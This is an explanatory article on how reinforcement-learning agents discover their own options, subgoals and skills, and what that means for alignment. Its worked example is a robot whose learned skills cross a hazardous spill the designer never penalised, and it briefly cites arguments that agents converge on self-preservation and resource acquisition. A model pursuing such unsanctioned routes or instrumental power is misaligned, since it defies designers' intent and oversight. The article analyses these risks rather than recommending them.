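# Alignment of agents that invent their own subgoals and skills

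## Actions, skills and subgoals: the background

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions, such as turning a robot's wheels, making a move in a game or editing a file. In the simplest designs, a programmer supplies the list of possible actions and the agent learns only when to take each one. Other agents build on that list by learning skills, which are reusable behaviours such as opening a door, and by pursuing subgoals, which are intermediate outcomes such as holding a key. Some do this without any task from a designer. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. These agents complicate it because the person who set the task, if anyone did, may not have written the skills or chosen the subgoals.

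Research on plans made of larger steps goes back to the early 1970s. Much of the theory took its present form in the 1990s, in a branch of machine learning called reinforcement learning.

### Four rooms and a parcel

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step, it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

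In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid of four rooms, two to the north and two to the south, with a doorway between each pair of neighbouring rooms. The robot starts in the north-west room, and a key lies in the north-east room. A parcel is in a locked store room that opens off the south-east room. A narrow patch of hazardous floor, such as a chemical spill, separates the store-room door from the rest of the building. The robot can move one cell north, south, east or west, and it picks up the key by stepping on it. Its state is therefore its cell and whether it holds the key. The designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the parcel, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else, including crossing the spill.

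A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they bring, counting later ones for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the parcel lies 12 steps due south of the key, straight across the spill. The reward arrives on the twelfth step and is discounted eleven times, so the value of standing on the key's cell with the key in hand is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. Walking round the spill takes two more steps and lowers the value to about 0.25. The best policy under this reward therefore crosses the spill, even though nobody told the robot to.

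The starting cell is ten steps further back, so its value is 0.9²¹, or about 0.11. Picking up the key gives no reward, yet the value almost triples between the start and the key. This difference between reward (what the robot receives now) and value (the discounted reward it can expect from there on) comes up often in arguments about subgoals.

A robot can learn this without knowing the map. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps a value estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step, it nudges the estimate for the pair it just tried towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

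### Options

A person would describe the robot's ten-step route to the key more simply, as "go through the east door, then get the key". Each of these two chunks can be formalized as an option, which *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines as a triple: an initiation set (the states where the option may start), a policy (what to do while it runs), and a termination condition (for each state, the probability that the option stops there).

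| | Go to the east doorway | Fetch the key |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation set | Every cell of the north-west room | The doorway and every cell of the north-east room |
| Policy | Shortest way to the doorway | Shortest way to the key |
| Termination condition | Stop with probability 1 at the doorway, 0 inside the room | Stop with probability 1 on the key's cell, 0 elsewhere |
| Moves on this route | East, east, south, east | East, east, north, north, east, north |
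| Starts at time | 0 | 4 |

Two kinds of policy are now at work. The low-level policies make ten choices, one per step. The high-level policy, which selects among options, makes only two, at time 0 and time 4, and its next decision falls due at time 10. Its decisions come at irregular intervals because options last as long as they last. Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms a semi-Markov decision process, an older kind of decision problem in which actions take varying amounts of time. The practical benefit is that the methods for learning and planning carry over. The value of an option o in state s is the reward it collects on the way plus the discounted value of wherever it stops:

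Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

where k is the number of steps the option took, s′ is the state it stopped in and E means the average over chance. From the doorway, fetching the key takes six steps, pays nothing and leads to a state worth 0.31, so the option is worth 0.9⁶ × 0.31, about 0.17.

An option's policy chooses each move based on the current state, so it can carry on if the robot slips, whereas a fixed string of moves (a macro-operator, in the older planning literature) goes wrong. The agent needed this ability in the original four-room experiment, because each move went in the intended direction only two times in three. It had eight built-in options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's exits. With the goal in a hallway, a standard planning procedure using these options had accurate values for every cell after two rounds. With single moves, the same two rounds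 reached only the cells within two steps of the goal.

They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. Planning with only the hallway options could not completely solve this task, because every option ended in a hallway. Adding the single moves back fixed the problem. An agent restricted to its skills can only plan for what those skills can reach, whoever made them. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the example of a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

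### Skill, subgoal, plan

The literature uses these words loosely, and Klissarov and colleagues note that "skill" has mostly been an informal term. A skill is a learned, reusable behaviour. An option is a skill defined formally, with its start and stop conditions. In recent work, one neural network often holds many skills, and a number or vector called the skill code, z, selects which one it carries out. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), an influential paper on learning skills without a reward function, uses "skill" to mean the policy with its code held fixed.

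A subgoal specifies an outcome but not the behaviour that reaches it. For the subgoal "be at the store-room door", the robot could have two different skills, one that crosses the spill and one that goes round it. Anyone who sees only the subgoal cannot tell which skill will run. An option can also have no particular target state, such as one that walks north for five steps and stops.

A plan is an arrangement of subgoals or options that the agent works out to reach a more distant goal. An example is the sequence door, key, store room, parcel. A trained high-level policy can produce the same sequence without planning, by picking the next option whenever the last one ends.

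### Who sets the subgoal?

To turn a subgoal into an option, Sutton and colleagues assign a number to each state where the option can stop. The target hallway gets 1 and the room's other exit gets 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to reach the target. Sutton and colleagues take the subgoals as given. There are broadly four answers to the question of where subgoals come from.

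The oldest source of skills and subgoals is the designer. A designer specified the eight hallway options, and several other formalisms of the 1990s also rely on one. In MAXQ, for example, a person lays out the whole tree of subtasks and the agent learns how to do each.

A second source of subgoals is the task reward. If every successful trip to the parcel passed over the key, an agent can identify the key as a subgoal from its record of successes and failures. In feudal reinforcement learning, which also dates from the 1990s, a high-level "manager" sets subgoals for a low-level "worker" and rewards the worker for reaching them. The designer still chooses the final task, but not the subgoals.

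Some agents have no task and learn from an intrinsic reward, which the learning method computes itself. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) derives such rewards from how an environment's states connect to each other, without using any information about the environment's own reward. *Diversity is All You Need* rewards skills for being easy to tell apart.

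The newest source of subgoals is a language model, a program trained on text, that writes its own plan. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), a planner module produces an ordered list of subgoals before the first action, each stating what to do but not how. At every turn the model names the active subgoal, compares its situation with it, and acts. In *C-World* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, one language model both plans and acts. It draws up a graph of subgoals, marks each complete or pending, and takes the steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, trace this division between planning and execution back to options and feudal learning. They describe the main risk as committing early to a plan that the agent cannot carry out. Unlike most other learned subgoals, these are written in readable sentences, but the agent's behaviour may not match them.

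The four categories overlap. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) lets an agent discover skills without a task reward but starts from recorded reference motions, so people have some influence over which skills it finds. Richard Sutton's proposed Oak architecture combines the second and third categories. *The Oak Architecture*, a NeurIPS talk abstract, describes an agent that constructs features of its experience, poses a subtask for each feature, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of what the option does, and plans with that model. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton argued that designers cannot build in every sub-problem an agent will need and conceded that there are no large-scale examples of Oak yet, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Sutton has left the startup Keen Technologies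 to found Oak Lab, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*.

### Measuring variety in bits

An agent with no task needs some other measure of whether its skills are any good. The usual one is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. For skill codes Z and states S, *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (2021) writes it as

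I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about which skill is running, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty left after a look at the state.

Give the robot four skills, draw one at random with equal chances, and let each end in a different room. Before looking, an observer faces four equally likely possibilities, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. After seeing which room the robot is in, the observer knows the skill and has none left. The skills carry 2 bits. If two of the four end in the same room, the observer is left with a coin-flip's worth of doubt half the time, and the figure falls to 1.5. If all four end in one place, it is zero. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which turn 2 bits into 1.39 "nats".)

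The measure doesn't depend on which places the skills reach. If the middle of the spill replaced one of the four rooms, the skills would still carry 2 bits, as long as the observer could tell the places apart.

### Means and ends

A terminal goal is wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is wanted only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy, in which case a healthier ice cream would please her better. Her choice looks the same either way. In the four rooms, the parcel is the terminal goal and the key is an instrumental goal, with zero reward but high value.

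Alice is a person whose goals a machine has to work out. A second body of writing concerns the machine's own instrumental goals. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) traces it to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, who argued that self-preservation and acquiring resources would serve a wide range of ends, so agents with very different terminal goals might converge on them. Skills complicate the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals, because getting the key is a means for the agent as a whole but the entire objective for the low-level policy, which was trained with a reward of 1 for getting the key and 0 for anything else.

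*You Are What You Eat* (2025) defines alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. Much current research uses a weaker definition. Scientists mostly don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so the working definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This behavioural definition suits skills well enough, provided that the intention is fixed in advance and covers the agent's methods as well as the outcome. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that a bad outcome does not by itself show misalignment, nor does a harmless one rule it out. Suppose the designer always meant the robot to keep off the spill but forgot to put that in the reward. The robot is misaligned if it crosses the spill, even if it comes to no harm,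 but not if it keeps to the dry floor and breaks a wheel on a loose tile.

A designer who chooses an agent's subgoals can at least say what each is for. Skills that an agent finds for itself raise three questions. The first is whether they tend to increase the agent's power. There is some reason to suspect that they do, because the key opens a fifth place for the robot to go, which helps with many tasks and also gives a variety-seeking agent one more distinguishable ending. The second is whether people can inspect them. Klissarov and colleagues hope that a sequence such as "reach the stairs", "descend to the first floor" will be easier to follow than forces at a robot's joints, but a discovered skill is identified by a code, not a name. The third is whether a person who wants the parcel fetched and the spill avoided can express this by choosing among skills that nobody designed with either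 in mind.

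## How agents find useful subgoals from tasks and maps

An agent could build an option around almost any state, so it needs a rule for deciding which options to keep. Some rules depend only on the map of the environment, meaning which states lead to which others, and some depend on the reward for a task. In both cases, the rule determines which intermediate steps count as useful, a choice a designer would otherwise have made by hand.

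### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck state is one that many routes between regions pass through. To find such states, a program treats the environment as a graph. Each state is a node, and an edge runs from one state to another if a single action can lead there.

Because the robot's state includes whether it holds the key, the graph of the four rooms contains the building twice, once without the key and once with it. The robot can get from the first copy to the second only by stepping on the key's cell. It can reach the store room only in the second copy, because the door opens only for a robot that has the key.

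Researchers have turned "many routes pass through it" into a formula in several ways, which Klissarov and colleagues set side by side. One is betweenness, which Şimşek and Barto brought to option discovery in 2008:

b(v) = Σ w(s,t) × σ(s,t,v) / σ(s,t)

The sum runs over all pairs of other states s and t. Here σ(s,t) is the number of shortest routes from s to t, σ(s,t,v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w(s,t) is a weight. If every weight is 1, the score depends only on the map. Şimşek and Barto instead set the weight to the reward the agent can expect on the way from s to t.

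Suppose each room has 25 cells. With the four doorways, that makes 104 cells outside the store room. This gives 103 states without the key (the robot cannot stand on the key's cell without picking it up) and 104 with it. Every route from a state without the key to another key-holding state passes through the state where the robot picks up the key. With weights of 1, that state therefore scores at least 103 × 103 = 10,609. Doorways also score well, because every shortest route between neighbouring rooms uses the door they share. A cell in the corner of a room lies on few shortest routes, so its score is low.

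The Q-Cut algorithm, from 2002, starts from a pair of states and looks for the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal would block every route between them. If the robot's moves always succeed, each edge has a weight of 1. Blocking the way from the start to the parcel takes only one edge, at the store-room door, which the robot can enter from one side only. Blocking the way from the start to the key takes two, because the rooms form a ring and the cut has to include a doorway in each direction. Q-Cut and betweenness can therefore pick different subgoals in the same building.

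McGovern and Barto's method of 2001 needs no map, only a record of trips that someone has sorted into successes and failures. It scores each state by its "diverse density":

DD(s) = Π P(s in trip) × Π (1 − P(s in trip))

The first product runs over the successful trips and the second over the failed ones, and P is the share of the trip's steps spent in state s. If any successful trip misses a state, that state scores zero, so only states common to all the successful trips can score above zero. The key does, however much the trips differ elsewhere. The starting cell does too, although its score is a little lower because the failed trips also begin there.

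Once a method picks a bottleneck, the agent trains an option to reach it, as it would for a subgoal that a designer chose.

These options transfer well because the doorways stay in the same place when the parcel moves. But some of these methods find subgoals only after the agent has solved the task several times, so they can't help it solve the task the first time. Most also need an explicit graph, which is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles or a camera. Klissarov and colleagues add that, with a few exceptions, nobody understands well how aiming at bottlenecks contributes to what the agent ultimately needs, such as more reward or faster planning.

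### Directions across the map

Machado and colleagues look for directions of travel instead of places. Their method starts from the same graph, written as a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − A

A has a 1 wherever two states are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere, and D lists each state's number of neighbours along its diagonal. An eigenvector e of L assigns each state a number such that multiplying by L only rescales them: Le = λe. When the eigenvalue λ is small, the numbers change slowly between neighbouring states.

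The four rooms, without the key and with each room shrunk to a single node, make a ring of four: north-west, north-east, south-east, south-west. The smallest eigenvalue is 0 and belongs to (1, 1, 1, 1), which is flat and so gives no direction. One eigenvector for the next eigenvalue, 2, is (−1, 0, 1, 0), which rises from the north-west room to the south-east room. (Machado and colleagues use a rescaled Laplacian, which has the same eigenvectors on this ring.)

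The intrinsic reward for a move from s to s′ is the height gained:

r(s, s′) = e[s′] − e[s]

Going from the north-west room to the north-east earns 1, and going on to the south-east earns another 1. Leaving the south-east room would earn -1, and the robot could regain that loss only later, when the reward would be discounted, so the option stops there. Flipping all the signs produces a second option that runs the other way. Machado and colleagues call options of this kind eigenoptions.

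Including the key changes the result. If we treat picking it up as a two-way link and leave out the store room, the ring becomes two rings joined at the north-east room. The gentlest slope (λ is about 0.29) then runs from the south-west room without the key to the south-west room with it. Its option fetches the key and carries it to the room furthest from where it lay, so picking up the key is a step in the option rather than its target.

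Doorways are often waypoints in the same sense. In the full-size, keyless four rooms, Machado and colleagues found that the first eigenoptions led to individual rooms, and only the fifth ended at the entrance to a doorway. They also calculated how many steps an agent exploring at random would need, on average, to get from one randomly chosen state to another. Adding options that led only to doorways made this number higher than with single moves alone. An agent that keeps choosing such options shuttles between rooms and rarely reaches the corners, because one option can undo dozens of single steps. The first few eigenoptions also slowed exploration, but adding enough of them made it much faster.

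This result weakens the intuition that a good subgoal is a bottleneck, such as a doorway. Bottleneck subgoals are very efficient for planning, where options add shortcuts and the planner still considers every other action. To explore, an agent also needs skills that end in out-of-the-way places.

According to Klissarov and colleagues, Jinnai and others showed in 2019 that an option joining the two states furthest apart on the second eigenvector is an effective way to cut the time a random walk takes to visit every state. Finding the best set of options for this purpose is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large maps. Researchers now estimate the eigenvectors with neural networks, without writing out the graph, and have used the resulting options in Atari games, 3D navigation and continuous control.

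### Learning options from the task reward

Both approaches choose a target and then train a policy to reach it. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) removes the target. The designer specifies only how many options the agent should have. The agent adjusts the options' policies, their stopping conditions and the high-level policy together to increase the return from the task.

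The adjustments follow gradients, which show how to change each parameter slightly to raise the return. For an option's policy, the rule makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that follows it, including rewards received after the option ends. An option trained to reach a subgoal doesn't learn from those later rewards, because its own reward stops at the subgoal.

The rule for stopping comes from the value of arriving in a state s with option o still running:

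U(o, s) = (1 − β) Q(s, o) + β V(s)

β is the probability that the option stops in s. Q(s, o) is the value of carrying on with it, and V(s) is the average value of letting the high-level policy choose afresh. Raising β slightly changes U in proportion to V − Q. The quantity that matters is therefore the advantage, A = Q − V. If A is positive, the update makes stopping less likely, and if A is negative, more likely.

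Suppose the robot reaches the doorway between the two northern rooms while running an option that would now take it back the way it came. Continuing has a value of 0.10 and choosing again has a value of 0.16, so A is −0.06 and the option becomes more likely to stop at the doorway. A few cells earlier, continuing had a value of 0.13 and choosing again 0.12, so the option becomes less likely to stop there. Over many trips, the option comes to stop where choosing again has a higher value than continuing.

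Bacon and colleagues tested this in the four rooms, with moves that failed one time in three. The goal started in a doorway and moved to a random cell in the lower right room after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 runs, the agent with learned options recovered faster than two agents that used single actions. Its options were more likely to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways as special. The first goal was in a doorway, which may account for some of this. An agent with eight learned options also beat DQN, a well-known agent that picks single actions, on three of four Atari games. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one to go up and the other to go down.

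### Managers and workers

Feudal reinforcement learning also relies on the task reward, but its manager sets explicit targets for a worker. The manager learns which targets lead to more task reward. In FeUdal Networks, a deep-learning version from 2017, the manager outputs a direction in a learned space of states, and the worker gets more reward the more closely the agent's movement matches that direction.

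HIRO, from 2018, has a simpler payment rule. The manager outputs g, the change of state it wants, and the worker's reward is

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

This reward is minus the straight-line distance between the target, s + g, and the state the worker reached, s′. Suppose the robot stands in the doorway that leads east from the north-west room to the north-east room, and the manager asks for "three cells east and three north", where the key lies. A step east leaves the robot 3.6 cells from the target and earns −3.6, while a step west earns −5.

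This formula doesn't refer to the parcel or anything else the designer rewards. If the designer added a penalty for crossing the spill, it would change the manager's reward but not the worker's. The manager could still learn to set targets that lead around the spill, but a worker heading for a target on the far side would have no reason to avoid the spill.

Klissarov and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether workers should see the task reward. Dayan and Hinton, who introduced feudal learning, argued that workers should not. FeUdal Networks gave the worker both the task reward and a reward for pursuing its subgoals. In 2023, Sutton and others found that options that respect the task reward are much more effective for planning. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet examined the trade-offs thoroughly.

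The manager and the worker learn at the same time, so a target that produced one movement earlier in training may produce another later. This makes the manager's old experience misleading. HIRO corrects for this by replacing each stored target with the one that would make the current worker most likely to repeat the actions it took at the time.

### Options that shrink or take over

Options learned purely from reward tend to get shorter over time, which is a well-known failure of this approach. Bacon and colleagues saw this in their own options and expected it, since single actions are enough to solve any MDP. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, a 2017 paper on extending the method, states that such options tend to disappear in the long run.

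If the high-level policy always picks the best option, V is that option's value, so the advantage A of any option is at most zero. Updates to the stopping rule can therefore raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Because the agent faces no penalty for reconsidering, it ends up doing so at every step.

Klissarov and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which a single option runs through every episode. The high-level policy then has nothing to decide, and the option is an ordinary policy for the whole task. In both cases the agent may score well, but it has learned no reusable skills.

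Bacon and colleagues patched the problem by adding a small constant, 0.01, to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified the patch in *When Waiting is not an Option*. They argued that options help agents with limited time to think, so the agent should be penalized by a deliberation cost, η, each time it switches. The stopping rule then uses A + η instead of A. With η = 0.02, the robot at the doorway still stops, because −0.06 + 0.02 is below zero, but it no longer drops an option that is only 0.01 worse than the alternative.

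Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, this is about a ninth of η, the cost per step when an agent switches at every step.

In the maze-like Atari game Amidar, agents trained without the cost soon stopped their options at every single step. With the cost, an option typically ran along a corridor and stopped at an intersection. The effect on scores was less tidy, as these results from Harb and colleagues show:

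| Game | No cost | η = 0.020 | η = 0.025 | η = 0.030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 285 | 777 | 567 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 6,800 | 8,700 | 2,450 |
| Breakout | 395 | 383 | 414 | 392 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 13,970 | 13,630 | 19,745 |

Some cost usually helped, but the best value differed between games, partly because the cost's effect depends on the size of the game's rewards. In Asterix, increasing the cost from 0.025 to 0.030 removed most of the gain. The designer has to choose η for each environment, so the length of the discovered skills depends partly on that choice.

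The problem is still open. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with one that the agent learns for each state and option pair. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) takes the underlying method beyond games and robots, applying it to neural networks that route each input through a few specialized parts, so that the network keeps the same parts for longer.

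### What hierarchy buys

Klissarov and colleagues give three main reasons to build agents that find their own subgoals and skills, despite the risks. An agent that commits to an option explores further than one that chooses each step separately. It also learns faster which decisions led to a reward, because it can pass the parcel's value back to the start in a few long jumps. And it can reuse skills, so a robot that has learned to fetch the key doesn't have to relearn this when the parcel moves.

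None of this raises the best achievable score, because an agent that chooses single actions can always match it. The agent often gives up a little performance to learn from less experience. But discovering a hierarchy sometimes takes more data and computation than solving the task directly, and options that suit one task can badly slow down learning in another. Klissarov and colleagues therefore recommend hierarchy for long tasks that share structure, such as those of web agents, household robots and open-ended games like Minecraft. They argue that a task's difficulty alone doesn't justify using it.

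Researchers have not agreed on what makes an option good. Bottlenecks, gentle slopes and distinguishable behaviour (used when agents learn without any task) are all proxies for something else the agent needs, mostly without a formal link to it. In one exception, Solway and colleagues defined the best hierarchy in 2014 as the one that most helps an agent learn a given range of tasks. But guarantees of this kind mostly apply to small environments with a known map, and Klissarov and colleagues leave open whether any one discovery method could work everywhere.

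### What the rules leave out

These methods keep behaviour that is useful on many routes, in many tasks, or for earning reward in a single task. None of them includes a term for whether people would accept the subgoal.

Every shortest route from the key to the store room crosses the spill, which raises the betweenness of its cells. If all the recorded successful trips crossed it, those cells pass the diverse-density test just as the key does. The Laplacian represents a cell covered in chemicals as an ordinary node. The option-critic does use the reward, but this reward favours the shorter route, so it learns to cross the spill.

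A designer who anticipates the spill can add a penalty for it. Bacon and colleagues point out that their method accepts any preference the designer can express as an extra reward or penalty, and other researchers have since built versions that learn safe policies. Tse and others found in 2025 that options from a reward-aware relative of the Laplacian explore differently around regions of negative reward.

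All these remedies need the penalty to be in place while the agent learns its options, before anyone knows what those options will be. A penalty added later, with the options left unchanged, can affect only which options the high-level policy picks. The option that crosses the spill is likely to have survived, because it is useful for every errand to the store room. The robot can then avoid the spill only if it has also learned a way around it.

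## How agents learn skills without any task

The methods described so far rely on a map, a record of past trips or a reward from a task. An agent can also learn skills with none of these, which researchers call unsupervised skill discovery. The agent learns from an intrinsic reward and gets a task later, if at all. Older methods of this kind reward the agent for learning skills that are easy to tell apart. Many newer ones also reward it for skills that cover distance.

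### A guessing game

If each of the robot's four skills ends in a different room, the mutual information between states and skills, I(S;Z), is 2 bits. To learn such skills from scratch, the robot needs a reward that rises with I(S;Z). But I(S;Z) depends on p(z|s), the probability that skill z is running given that the robot is in state s. This probability is unknown and changes whenever the skills do.

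Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, got round this by training a second network to estimate it. This network, now usually known as the discriminator, looks at a state and gives a probability q(z|s) for each skill code. The derivation takes two lines:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

E is the average over skill codes and the states they lead to. The first line rewrites the definition. The second holds because no estimate can have a higher average log-probability than the true distribution, so a poor discriminator understates the mutual information. The expression in the brackets then serves as the reward for reaching state s with skill z:

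r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a skill code z at random from p(z).
2. Run the policy with that code until the episode ends.
3. Give the discriminator a state that the robot reached, and read off its probability for z.
4. Reward the robot by the formula, then adjust the policy to earn more and the discriminator to guess better.

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25, so −log₂ p(z) is 2 bits. The rest depends on the discriminator:

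| Probability given to the correct code | Reward in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | −2.32 |

A probability of 0.25 is no better than chance, so the reward is zero. If all four skills reach 0.97, the average reward is 1.96 bits, just short of the maximum of 2. Better guesses improve the scores of both the policy and the discriminator, which makes training more stable than in methods that give two networks opposing objectives.

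In the original method, the discriminator uses only the first and last states of a run, and the agent can also learn p(z) so that it more often chooses skills that earn more reward. *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN) changed both. Its discriminator uses every state, so the agent gets a reward at every step. DIAYN also keeps p(z) uniform. With a learned p(z), the agent mostly practiced skills that were already distinctive and soon used only a handful.

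DIAYN also adds a bonus for acting randomly. A skill that acts randomly must keep well away from the others to stay recognisable. In a grid world, the best solution divides the cells evenly among the skills.

A simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over without a task reward. Gregor and colleagues put an agent in a 6-by-6 grid with three blocks it could push, using a variant that infers the agent's actions instead of a code. The agent reached 7.1 nats (about 10 bits), or roughly 1,200 distinguishable outcomes. It can stand in at most 36 places, so most of that variety came from where the blocks ended up. It learned to move around first and to push blocks later, although the reward had no term for blocks.

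### Why many skills barely move

The robot doesn't need four rooms to earn its 2 bits. Four neighbouring cells will do, provided the discriminator can tell them apart.

*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason why maximizing mutual information can produce skills that involve little movement. Stretching, shrinking or reversibly relabeling the states doesn't change their mutual information with the skill codes. Infinitely many solutions therefore tie for best, and training tends to settle on the easiest to learn. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, that solution is to give each code its own joint angles. In the paper's experiments with DIAYN and a related method, DADS, Ant learned to hold poses in place.

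*Diversity is All You Need* reported livelier behavior, with simulated ants that jumped and walked, though never in a straight line. The set-up may explain part of the difference. Researchers often get a robot to travel by giving the discriminator only the robot's x and y coordinates. This works, but it means a person has already decided which differences between skills matter.

The reward also discourages exploration. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) calculated the reward from a perfectly trained discriminator when there are N equally likely skills. A state that only one skill visits gives a reward of log 1 + log N, which is log N. For a state that no skill has visited, the discriminator has no data, and they assume that it assigns equal probability to every skill. The reward is then log(1/N) + log N, which is 0. With ten skills, an agent can receive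 3.32 bits per step in familiar states, but it receives nothing for its first step into a new room. If the discriminator has an extra "none of these" category for unfamiliar states, the reward there falls towards minus infinity.

Their result also covers methods such as DADS, which start from the other way of writing mutual information, H(S) − H(S|Z). Gregor and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2016. The agent got a low reward for going to a new state, even though it might be the start of a new skill, because the discriminator had not yet learned to recognise that state.

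Campos and colleagues then tested both kinds of method in a 10-by-10 maze with narrow passages, using ten skills and episodes of 50 steps. Most of the skills divided up the first room, and together the ten covered no more of the maze than an untrained policy that moved at random. In practice the discriminator made confident guesses in parts of the maze that no skill had reached, where the theory assumes it would rate every skill as equally likely. This didn't increase coverage, because a skill could earn its full reward by stepping just inside its own region.

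Their alternative first collects states from across the environment, then assigns a code to each region, and finally trains skills to reach those regions. In this maze it learned skills that covered the whole space, but only because an oracle supplied the states. The exploration algorithm that had worked in a simpler maze failed here. So the method fixes the problem with the reward but still needs some other way to explore.

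### Paying for distance

Park, Choi and colleagues changed the reward instead. In their method, LSD, a skill code is a direction, and a learned function φ gives every state a position in a space with the same number of dimensions as the code. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The dot product measures how far the step went in direction z. It resembles the "height gained" that Machado and colleagues used for eigenoptions, except that the agent learns φ together with the skills. Over an episode, the rewards add up to (φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z, so walking back and forth earns nothing in total.

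On its own, this reward has a loophole, because training could multiply φ by a million and the robot would earn a million times as much for standing almost still. LSD closes the loophole with a constraint:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is a distance between states, and two states can be no further apart in φ than in d. To earn more reward, the robot has to travel further, as measured by d.

Suppose φ is the robot's position on the grid and z points east. A step east earns 1, a step west earns −1, and a step north or south earns 0. A skill that stops in the next cell east earns 1 in total and a skill that goes ten cells east earns 10, whereas the mutual-information reward could be the same for both.

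What the agent learns depends heavily on the distance measure d. LSD uses the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that describe two states. With this measure, the simulated Ant robot learned to travel in many directions without any hint about coordinates. But a robot arm next to a puck can achieve a large distance by waving its gripper without moving the puck, because the gripper's position counts as much as the puck's. The measure also means little for camera images, where a small movement can change many pixels.

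*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) made d larger for changes that the agent's current skills rarely produce. Here d is roughly the square of the change divided by its usual variance. If the gripper's position typically varies by 10 centimetres per step and the puck's by 1 centimetre, a 10-centimetre change counts as 1 for the gripper and 100 for the puck. As the agent gets better at moving the puck, the puck's usual variance grows and the reward for moving it shrinks.

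They tested this in a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, none of which gave any reward during training. After about 4,000 episodes, the sliding cabinet had a large distance value, so the agent practised opening it. Once it could do that, the value fell and the agent moved on to harder changes, such as lifting the kettle and opening the microwave. Its 16 skills managed 10 of the 13 tasks on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and none for DADS. (A task counted if at least one of 50 runs achieved it.)

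A third option is to measure distance in time. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, set d to the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. Neighbouring states are one step apart, so the constraint reduces to

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for each single step

This works with images because the number of steps between two places doesn't depend on what they look like. Since φ has few dimensions (two for a simulated humanoid), training tends to use them to represent the longest journeys available and to ignore details such as leg positions. METRA was the first method of its kind to teach both a quadruped and a humanoid to move in many directions from camera images alone. The designers helped a little by colouring the floor so that the images showed the robot's location.

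### Results from 2026

METRA remains the baseline that new methods usually try to beat. On two robot-arm tasks in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026), METRA scored 0.81 for closing a box and 0.76 for pushing a coffee cup, while DIAYN scored 0.59 and 0.62. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds symmetry into the skills, since a four-legged robot faces much the same problem after turning 90 degrees. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) introduces CSF, a simpler relative of METRA that drops the distance constraint and trains φ to match each movement with its own code better than with other codes.

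The strongest recent results come from a separate group. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) identified two faults in these methods and built GenDa to fix them. The first fault is that the same code z leads to different behaviour at different points in training, but the agent's memory still stores old runs under their original codes. GenDa relabels each stored run with the direction it took according to the current φ.

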